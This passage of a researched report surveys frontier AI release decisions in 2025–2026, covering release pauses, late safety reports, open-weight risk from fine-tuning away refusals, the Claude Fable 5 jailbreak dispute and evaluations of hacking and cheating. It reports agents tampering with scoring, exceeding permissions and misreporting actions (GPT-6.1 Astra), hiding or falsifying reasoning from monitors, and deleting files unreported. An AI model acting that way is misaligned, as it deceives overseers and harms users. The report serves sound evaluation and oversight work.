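The release pause is the only one of the six decisions that Anthropic or OpenAI attributed to a shortcoming in its filters. The others depended mainly on what a model could do, how it behaved, or safeguards that were ready. In the passage Johnson quotes, Amodei wrote that the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He did not name the models or describe the standard, so outsiders will not be able to tell when the pause ends whether the classifiers have met it.

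Amodei called the delays to release and internal use costly, and the training delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, which a footnote to the essay says will recover "some (but far from all)" of the lost time, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model As Amodei Calls For Laws* (2026), a repost of a TechCrunch report.

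Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, 11 days after its stock market debut. The essay may not have caused the rise, because rumours had spread over the weekend that the company had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. Nolan also describes pressure on the company to be more cautious. A coalition had recently declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI company, and more than 100 protesters had gathered outside its headquarters on the day of the debut. A public delay could help Anthropic's reputation as well as its safety.

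### Models released before their safety reports

All six decisions come from companies that chose to explain themselves. Three releases of 2025 are less flattering to the industry.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Company's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 25 March 2025 | Short model card on 16 April | The release was experimental |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 14 April 2025 | No system card | It was not a frontier model |
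| Grok 4 (xAI) | 9 July 2025 | Model card on 20 August | An adviser said xAI had run the tests |

Tulsee Doshi, who led product work on Gemini, told TechCrunch that Google had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and attacked it in red-team exercises. She said Google would publish a model card, a short report like a system card, when the model became generally available. But anyone could use the "experimental" model for free in the Gemini app within days of its launch. When the card came out, experts complained to TechCrunch that it lacked detail and did not mention Google's Frontier Safety Framework.

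In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the commitments it had made at the Seoul summit. The company told *Time* that it was keeping those commitments and that its models went through rigorous checks, including by UK AISI. The complaint was mainly about when the public could see the test results, rather than whether Google had tested the model.

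OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 is stronger on substance, because a clearly weaker model can reasonably get less scrutiny. Two days after GPT-4.1, OpenAI released the more capable o3 with a full system card. In May, it put some safety results for GPT-4.1 on a public web page. The problem is that OpenAI decided for itself which models count as "frontier", and it announced only after releasing GPT-4.1 that the model didn't qualify.

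xAI's delay was the longest, at six weeks. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised the company for launching Grok 4 without a report. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it had run evaluations of dangerous capabilities, but xAI had not published the results. Competitors have an interest in criticising xAI, though in this case anyone could confirm that the report was missing.

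All three companies said or implied that they had tested their models, and a missing report doesn't prove that a company skipped its tests. But outsiders need published results to compare them with the company's promises, and the companies did not publish on time even though they were under little visible pressure to delay. Each company lost very little by publishing late, since customers could already use the model.

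### Shortened testing

The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for safety tests from months to days. Some testers had less than a week with o3 before its planned launch, whereas GPT-4 testers had six months in 2022 and 2023. One GPT-4 tester said that testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only two months into the work. Other critics said that OpenAI sometimes tested an earlier version of a model than the one it released.

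OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them, and that it tested thoroughly for catastrophic risks. It said the earlier versions were basically identical to the final ones. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems at the time, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

Automation saves much more time on benchmarks than on expert red teaming. If the former GPT-4 tester is right, a one-week test could have missed abilities that a two-month test found. Outside evaluators have since reported short testing periods, such as Apollo's three days with Astra, which suggests that the pressure on testing time continued into 2026.

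Anonymous testers may have complaints about their employer that bias their accounts, and the newspaper's report does not establish that OpenAI missed anything dangerous in o3. Still, the report gives readers a reason to ask how long a company tested a model before they give much weight to tests that found no problems.

### Other explanations for a delay

Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the companies that made them. A company can cite safety as the reason for a delay that also had commercial or technical reasons. For example, large models are expensive to run, so a developer short of computing power may prefer to serve a few partners first. The public accounts of Mythos Preview and Astra don't show that this happened, but an outsider would have trouble ruling it out. Governments can also influence a launch, as when GPT-5.6 began with limited access at the US government's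 request.

Amodei argues that Anthropic's record supports its strategy, writing that the company has "given up revenue or substantial chunks of our commercial lead" at many points. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is less impressed. He thinks that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and at other times is forced to act by circumstances in ways that are not obvious.

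Knowing whether the company had committed itself before it saw the result helps separate these explanations. Anthropic had published the weapons threshold for Opus 4 in advance, and OpenAI had published the Critical level for Astra, so readers could at least check whether each company did roughly what it had said it would do. For Mythos Preview, GPT-6.1 and the November pause, the companies acted on standards they had not spelled out beforehand. Those decisions may have been just as careful, but no published rule required them, so they don't show that a rule can bind a company.

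The sample is also skewed. The public record understates how often gates work if companies abandon models after bad tests without saying so, and overstates it if they see troubling results, decide they are acceptable and quietly release the models. Nobody outside the companies knows which happens more often, so the number of known cancellations can't be used to calculate how often models fail.

Even the clearest pauses have been temporary. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic stopped parts of its work after its own security incidents and had resumed most of it under new safeguards by the start of September. A pause should end once safeguards fix the problem, but outsiders cannot tell from the resumption alone whether that happened or the company lost patience.

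Jackson objects to leaving the decision to companies. He argues that even if OpenAI keeps choosing well, Anthropic might exploit OpenAI's delays, and Google, SpaceXAI and Meta have strong reasons to push past safety concerns to catch up. The known cases partly fit this worry, since the companies that held models back in 2026 were the two leaders, but there are too few cases to show how a company that was behind would act.

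### Models that may never be released

The next release decisions may be harder. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) draws on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with debates at or around the two companies. They said the companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely.

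One reason the sources gave is that reinforcement learning, which makes models more capable, also makes them better at gaming the rewards they are trained on. Another is that the most advanced internal models were writing out less of their reasoning, and some had hidden it or given a false account of it to satisfy monitors. If the sources are right, the behaviour tests that stopped GPT-6.1 will become less reliable as models become more dangerous.

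The sources were anonymous, and "many employees" is imprecise. Their fears are not test results, and worried employees may be more willing than others to talk to a reporter. Still, they are describing models that almost nobody else has seen. Several also told Axios that they expected executives to choose profit over safety. An OpenAI spokesperson responded that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic pointed to its delay in pretraining and said it might hold back even to its own disadvantage.

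Some people favour keeping the most powerful models inside AI companies and selling only products built with them. The risks of internal use would remain, as Anthropic's spokesperson acknowledged: "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

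## Deciding whether to publish the weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them or monitor their use, unlike one that hosts the model. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, describes the resulting risk of misuse as "persistent and irreversible" when the model has dangerous abilities.

Test results are weaker evidence of safety when a developer publishes a model's weights than when it hosts the model. Suppose a model refuses 99% of dangerous requests. If the developer hosts it, customers will use the version that was tested, and the developer can work on the other 1%. If it publishes the weights, a serious attacker will train the refusals away before using the model, so the 99% figure won't apply. A low capability score is also less reassuring, since an attacker can train the model on the tasks it failed.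 And the developer can't take the weights back when people find better ways to use the model. Before publishing, it therefore has to estimate what the model could do after a competent person has modified it to cause harm.

### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the fullest example of such a test when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call the method malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

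OpenAI first rewarded the larger gpt-oss model for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. OpenAI then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, the model was trained to search the web while reasoning and given specialist data, including laboratory procedures with deliberate mistakes. For hacking, it was trained on 264 competition-style challenges. OpenAI left out self-improvement because it judged the model to be far from the High capability level in that area.

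The researchers compared their results with those of o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already placed below High, and those of the best open models of the time.

In biology, the hostile training greatly raised the model's score on a set of written questions about creating biological threats. The released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the retrained model scored above the approximate expert score of 20%. The retrained model still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. On SecureBio's tests, it scored about the same as o3.

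The hacking training had very little effect. The model still performed worse than o3, and neither could complete any of five simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from general problems, such as managing its time badly or giving up too soon on a promising approach, rather than from gaps in security knowledge. The researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching downloaded code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to go unnoticed on a live system probably could not.

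The comparison with open models was closer. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. But the retrained version was generally the most capable, and it beat DeepSeek's R1 by roughly three to five points on SecureBio's tests. On TroubleshootingBench, even the unmodified gpt-oss clearly outscored the other open models. OpenAI had not given those models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably overstates the retrained version's lead.

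According to OpenAI's model card, its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High in both areas, even after the hostile training. OpenAI also concluded that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

METR (2025), an outside organization, reviewed the method after OpenAI shared an early draft of the study. METR did not assess the model's overall capabilities or the merits of publishing its weights. Its review is therefore evidence about how well OpenAI measured the risk, but not about whether OpenAI was right to accept it.

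The finding that further training barely improved hacking does not carry over to newer models. Z.ai, a Chinese developer formerly called Zhipu, released the open model GLM-5.2 in June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 two months later. According to the model card for *GLM-5.3*, both use the same base model, and every improvement came from later training. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on tests of exploiting software flaws. Z.ai may have spent far more on this training than OpenAI assumed an attacker would. Even so, anyone who judged GLM-5.2 by its June scores would have badly underestimated how well it could hack after further training.

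### Marginal risk as a decision rule

OpenAI put more emphasis on marginal risk for gpt-oss than for earlier releases, because it would have few ways to intervene once the weights were public. Marginal risk is the harm attackers could do with a new model beyond what they could do with the models they already have. In a simple version of this approach, a developer publishes the weights if the marginal risk is small.

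Suppose the best open model scores 40 on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, experts consider a score of 55 dangerous, and developers accept releases that score up to 3 points above the best open model. A new model that scores 43 after hostile training passes. The next four releases could then score 46, 49, 52 and 55, so the fifth release would reach the dangerous level without any developer breaking the rule.

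An absolute limit solves this problem. If developers also had to stay below 55, the fifth model would fail. Wallace and colleagues recommend considering absolute risk because a series of small increases could bring open models to High or Critical. The limit works only if developers keep to it even after a competitor has crossed it. The marginal rule would then permit publication and the absolute limit would not, so a developer needs to decide in advance which takes priority.

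The marginal rule also depends on the baseline. OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals as a rough upper limit on the help an attacker could get from a closed model through jailbreaks. If o3's safeguards worked well, many attackers could not get that much help, and comparing an open model with the version without refusals would understate the added risk. The baseline can also change during the assessment. Two of the three open models that OpenAI used for comparison came out too late for SecureBio's analysis. And test scores don't measure everything that matters to an attacker, such as how easy a model is to run or retrain.

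### The case for openness

Open models have benefits that tests for dangerous abilities don't measure. UK AISI points out that organisations can run them privately without sending data to the developer, adapt them to particular tasks, and rely on them without worrying that the developer will change or withdraw them. Some safety research also requires access to the weights, including work by one of UK AISI's teams. Meta argues that publishing the weights lets the wider community inspect a model and test it independently.

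The best example of a defensive benefit is Hugging Face's investigation of the July break-in. After American models refused to help, Hugging Face used one that Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) identifies as GLM-5.2. Z.ai also says its models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in the Linux kernel, and it offers to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But a developer can do this work with a model on its own servers, so this second benefit doesn't require published weights.

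Publishing the weights can also help a smaller company compete. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot AI stopped taking new subscribers three days after unveiling its model Kimi K3 because it had run short of computing power. If Moonshot published the weights, other companies could serve the model on their own machines.

In the United States, people who favor publishing weights often point to competition from China. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely, and that no American open model competes with them on price and performance. Hedlin (2026) argues in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the government should make safer open models a national priority. The argument is fairly strong for an American model no more capable than the Chinese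 ones, because publishing its weights would add little risk. It is much weaker for a model that would be the most capable open model in the world.

Hedlin's proposal also requires safeguards that still work after the weights are published, and these are hard to build. OpenAI halved some of the biology material in gpt-oss's training data, but found no substantial effect on biology scores when it compared the model with o4-mini, whose data had not been filtered this way. More thorough filtering might do better. Wallace and colleagues expect that keeping open models safe as they improve will require new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks.

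### Open release as one of Meta's options

Meta's current framework treats open release as one of five possible forms of deployment, alongside internal, limited, controlled (for a percentage of users) and closed deployment. Staff record the planned form early in development, and it determines how they test the model.

For a closed release, Meta assumes that attackers can only send requests and try jailbreaks. If it might publish the weights, or let customers train the model through an API, it also assumes that attackers can retrain the model. Testers then have to train the model in the dangerous subject themselves to estimate the most it could do, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. They may also consider how much an attack would cost and whether the attacker could get the necessary computing power, materials or laboratory.

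Meta rates a model's hacking risk separately for each form of deployment. Testers start with simple challenges. If the model solves at least 75% of those in any category within ten attempts, Meta provisionally rates it High for that deployment and holds it back until harder tests are finished. The same model could therefore score below 75% in every category with the tools in Meta's app but reach that threshold after the extra training required for an open release. In that case, Meta could offer the model as a product and keep the weights private.

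The framework does not forbid Meta from publishing a High model, but the required safeguards would have to work even against people who can retrain the model, which would be very hard. One of Meta's example standards for biology is that a model should refuse or safely answer at least 80% of dangerous requests, and at least 40% when the requests use typical jailbreaks. Meeting this standard would offer little protection once the weights were published if an attacker could easily remove the refusals, as OpenAI's researchers did.

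Meta also promises to update its published safety report if it releases the weights of a model that was previously closed. This is useful because months of safe use behind filters is weak evidence of what people will do with the weights.

### China's open releases in 2026

Most of the capable open models are Chinese. In September 2026, Hedlin listed GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 among them.

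When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, it said it would hold back the weights for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. In the meantime, it would test and strengthen its controls and give selected security partners access. eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.ai published the weights in late August.

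A two-week delay gives less protection for an open model than for a hosted one. Filters that Z.ai built in that time protect only its own service, users can retrain the model to remove any new refusals, and the company acknowledged that it would not be able to control how people modified the model. The lasting benefit is that defenders have time to fix flaws before attackers get the weights. Two weeks is short for that, when Z.ai's public list covered 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

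Z.ai could perhaps have started its safety review earlier. Its model card says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected", but Axios reports that the company had specifically trained the model to find vulnerabilities. A developer that trains a model in a dangerous skill can plan the safety review before training begins.

Before outsiders had finished testing Kimi K3, Moonshot set 27 July as the date for publishing its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out four days before that date. The two institutes had K3 attack a simulated company network with no active defenders, a 32-step task that they estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 exploit tasks, K3 never managed to run code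 of its choice, while the best models did so in an average of 20. However, K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying.

Outside tests often come too late to influence the decision to publish. CAISI (2026) finished assessing GLM-5.2 about three weeks after Z.ai released the weights. It found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did, but appeared harder to jailbreak than other Chinese open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks in SaferAI's tests, whereas Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not complete the hacking test on it.

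These refusal results matter more for casual users, who will probably run a model without modifying it, than for determined attackers. UK AISI got past DeepSeek V4 Pro's occasional refusals just by asking again. It also says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to bring out their full ability. GLM-5.3's improvement over GLM-5.2 suggests that the underestimate could be large when an attacker can afford serious retraining.

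Open models may also behave worse when nobody intends harm. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open models did worst in a December comparison of how AI agents behave.

People disagree about how dangerous the hacking ability is. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, linked to GLM-5.3's launch page when he warned in August that such models would "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* argues that the alarm may be exaggerated, citing K3's failure to run code of its choice. OpenAI sells closed models and has an interest in the warning. But K3 is weak evidence about GLM-5.3, which is probably the better attacker. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench against 24% for GLM-5.2, and Z.ai reports a much larger improvement for GLM-5.3.

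### Whether one company's gate still matters

If an open model soon matches a closed one, holding back the closed model only delays public access to similar capabilities. Several testers have estimated the length of this delay. Barry estimated the gap for GLM-5.3 in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI, and CAISI estimated the overall gap for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

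| Open model | Tester | What the tests covered | Comparable closed model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Overall ability | Not named | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Overall ability | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Long attacks on simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
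| GLM-5.3 | Barry | Hacking | Not named | 6–7 months |

UK AISI found that for most of 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed models in hacking. It values this gap because defenders with access to the best closed models can fix flaws before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. A restricted release like that of Mythos Preview is one way to use this time. Less than five months after Anthropic's partners received that model, Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.3, which Anthropic rated nearly as good as Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws. Barry's estimate implies a longer head start, since it puts GLM-5.3 at about the level of the best closed models of early 2026, before Mythos Preview. The two assessments may differ because exploiting flaws is only one part of hacking.

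Restricting access to a model may also slow competitors that are behind. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models, meaning that Chinese developers train their own models on the American models' answers. If so, a company that keeps a model private withholds training material from competitors as well as a tool from attackers. But the committee was arguing for tougher policy towards China, and outsiders can't easily establish how much Chinese developers depend on these answers.

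Once an open model matches a closed one, filters on the closed model protect much less. Attackers also have a reason to switch if the open model is cheaper. UK AISI estimated that a long network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, a closed model, and $46 with GLM-5.2, an open one. Developers may then cite the competitor's model as a reason to relax their own safeguards, as OpenAI's framework allows under certain conditions. If the competitor's model is open, that justification lasts indefinitely because nobody can withdraw the weights.

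The argument that open models make gates pointless applies only to abilities that open models already have, so it does not cover Astra's ability to attack hardened systems if open models remain months behind. It also has little bearing on a model like GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI cancelled because it exceeded its permissions and misreported its actions. Such a model can harm the customers who use it, for example by deleting the wrong files, even if open models have the same faults.

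## What happened after release

Once a model is on sale, many more people use it than tested it, and some look for weaknesses that the testers missed. Their findings can expose mistakes in the tests that led to the release.

| Finding after release | What may have gone wrong before it |
|---|---|
| Someone gets past the safeguards | The red team missed a weakness, or the developer misjudged which requests to block |
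| An outside tester gets a higher capability score | The developer's elicitation was too weak, or its tests were too easy |
| Agents misbehave more often than the developer expected | The tests were unlike real work, or the model recognised them |
| A kind of harm occurs that nobody tested for | The developer's list of dangers was incomplete |

A period without reported problems is harder to interpret, because a criminal who gets past a filter has no reason to report it, and a user may never notice that an agent cheated.

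### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and took it offline three days later, after the US government acted on a reported jailbreak. Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic gave only to a few trusted partners, so the case for selling Fable 5 to the public depended on its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before launch. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the planned release several times and heard no objection.

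On the evening of 11 June, Amazon told administration officials that its researchers had found a way past Fable's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws and written code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate. Nolan (2026), in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, reports that it is unclear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request.

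Accounts of the next day conflict. White House adviser David Sacks said the administration asked Amodei to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and reluctantly imposed controls after he refused. An Anthropic source said the company had 90 minutes to take down both models and received no details of the threat. That evening the government barred all foreign nationals from using the models, including Anthropic employees living in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it cut off every user. Nolan describes this as the first time the US government had used export controls to halt access to a commercial AI model already in wide public use.

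The government was worried mainly because the underlying model was so capable. An official told Axios that no other model had passed the bar set by Mythos, which would make a flaw in Fable's safeguards more serious than the same flaw in a weaker model's. Another source accused Anthropic of dismissing the finding as isolated instead of fixing the problem or pausing access. The government reportedly also suspected that a China-linked group had used the jailbreak, but its evidence is unknown, and Anthropic said the White House had not raised the matter with the company.

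Anthropic had decided that the model was too dangerous to release without these safeguards. Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* argues that if users could easily get around them, the public version might be too dangerous as well.

Anthropic replied that Fable had done nothing that weaker models could not do. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all find the same flaws, and every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5. Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the model had given help that defenders need. Anthropic's comparisons are good evidence that the reported finding was minor, but much weaker evidence about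 what a more determined attacker could have got out of Fable.

Anthropic then trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so users still get an answer, but from a weaker model. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

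Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* reports that CAISI reviewed the safeguards before the US lifted the controls. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, Anthropic had not badly overestimated the original safeguards. But this is Anthropic's summary of CAISI's opinion, and the Center for AI Safety notes that officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. The 99% figure also covers only one technique, and a classifier trained to stop that technique may do less well against the next.

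### How serious a jailbreak has to be

The dispute was partly about what a release standard should require. A rule against any jailbreak is easy to apply, because one confirmed bypass is enough to withdraw a model. But Albergotti (2026) points out in *US limits use of Anthropic AI models Fable 5 and Mythos* that every AI model so far has been jailbroken, so the rule would keep all advanced models off the market. The alternative is to accept some jailbreaks and limit the harm they allow. Anthropic already worked this way in 2025, when its standard for protecting Claude Opus 4 called for safeguards "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model's weapons-related abilities.

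Fable's classifiers are deliberately stricter than necessary. They are meant to block requests that mostly help attackers, such as writing ransomware, and professional attack work, such as developing exploits. They also block many requests that are probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only requests in this margin past the classifiers, while a universal one unlocks a whole class of harmful help. Anthropic considered Amazon's finding minor, and on 30 June it knew of no universal jailbreak of Fable. The margin helps explain why the two sides disagreed about the same result. The safeguards had failed to block something they were set to block, but Anthropic thought it hardly needed blocking.

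Anthropic and partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a shared scale for such cases. It has four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Weaker models or public tools can do the same | The jailbreak greatly speeds up even experts |
| Breadth | It works for one narrow task | It works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
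| Discoverability | Finding it takes specialist knowledge | It is already public |

In a fuller draft, Anthropic adds up the four scores to get a level from 0 to 4, with each level several times more serious than the one below. Assessors may raise the level, for instance if no quick fix exists, but may not lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak gets level 0. Amazon's finding, as Anthropic describes it, would probably have been rated level 0.

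The level a jailbreak receives depends on when someone scores it. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbreak that gets a model to find Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the capability gain is zero. Like other measures of marginal risk, the score falls as ordinary models improve.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares the proposal to the software industry's scoring system for ordinary security flaws. Such a score is only useful if people agree on what it measures, but 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* describes a rival score. It runs from 0 to 10, with 40% of the weight on how many developers and models a technique affects, so a trick that works on every model scores higher. On Anthropic's scale, the score falls if other models can already provide the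 same help. The two systems could therefore rank the same pair of jailbreaks in opposite orders.

Anthropic also has an interest in a scale that would have given its model's jailbreak a low score. Involving competitors and a company that reported the problem makes the scale more credible, but it doesn't settle who assigns the score when a developer and a government disagree.

### UK AISI's December test of Astra

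Later tests can also show whether a developer was too cautious. OpenAI had rated GPT-6 Astra as Critical for hacking after expert tests on only two kinds of hardened software. On 1 December 2026, UK AISI published results from tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. The institute built the network with the security firm SpecterOps over five months, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike UK AISI's earlier networks, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find.

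| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour UK AISI had not seen in its networks before. The institute said the results support OpenAI's view that both models meet the Critical threshold. Twelve successes in 12 attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, but the difference would hardly matter to an attacker.

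The test conditions were much easier than those of a real attack with the public product. AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the testers disabled the models' cyber safeguards. No security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The test therefore strongly supports a capability rating but gives almost no information about whether OpenAI's safeguards are good enough.

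UK AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, before the model's launch, and published the results about two weeks after the launch.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating

The AI safety firm Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December. The tracker compares how often agents running on 20 models cheat on tasks. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps them private so that developers can't train on them. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, cheating in 0.8% of runs. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0%, and its Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%.

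*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a forbidden boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent that was supposed to free up disk space deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without reporting it.

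OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because of how it behaved, so the 0.8% score of GPT-6.2 Astra, the version it did release, is mildly encouraging. But the scores are averages over scenarios that Gray Swan chose, and each scenario counts equally however often users would meet it, so this score doesn't mean that the model cheats on 0.8% of ordinary tasks. The difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, which scored 1.1%, may be noise, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too large to be noise.

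Cheating rates also change with the task and the instructions. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), a study from the security company Dreadnode, tested 22 models on 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% honestly, so the pass rate overstated the models' capability. The harshest warning cut the tendency to cheat from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when warned.

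Honest work on everyday tasks also doesn't guarantee restraint elsewhere. In September, after GPT-6 Astra's release, Constantin (2026) reported a 29.2% rate of attacks on simulated open-source projects in *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*. Before release, UK AISI had recorded a 12% rate of attacks on simulated outsiders when Astra's instructions did not mention internet access. The two figures show that a buyer can learn little from a single rate about how a model will behave in a new setting. They don't show that the model got worse, because the scenarios may have differed.

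Gray Swan also runs public red-teaming competitions. In the latest, in November, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to get past models' defences, and 2.8% of the attempts worked. Only about a quarter of the participants ever succeeded, although someone who tried 100 times would have had about a 94% chance of succeeding at least once if every attempt were equally likely to work. Many may have given up early, but skill probably mattered a great deal too, so an average success rate understates what the best attackers can do.

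### When to test a released model again

A test result applies to a particular model with particular tools, and developers change both after launch. Even an unchanged model may behave differently when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also worked together. A developer that tests single agents and later sells teams of them therefore needs new tests.

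Later versions of a model need testing even if the name stays the same. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview completed UK AISI's older simulated network attack in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version completed it in 6 of 10, a difference that could easily be chance. But UK AISI reported that the newer version also completed a second network attack, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts. The median time to break into Zero Energy fell by almost two-thirds between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

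Better elicitation also makes results out of date, possibly sooner than testers expect, because forecasts of AI hacking ability have been too low. UK AISI tracks the length of tasks, in human working time, that the best models complete 80% of the time. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every eight months. By February 2026 it had cut its estimate to 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, and newer models exceeded that projection too. Over a year, task length would multiply by about 2.8 under the first estimate and about 5.9 under the second. A developer that used the first estimate to set an expiry date for its test results would have set it too late.

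An incident is the clearest reason to test again, and the new test should cover more than the original failure. After adding a filter to stop a jailbreak, for example, a developer needs to try variations on the technique and count how many harmless requests the filter blocks.

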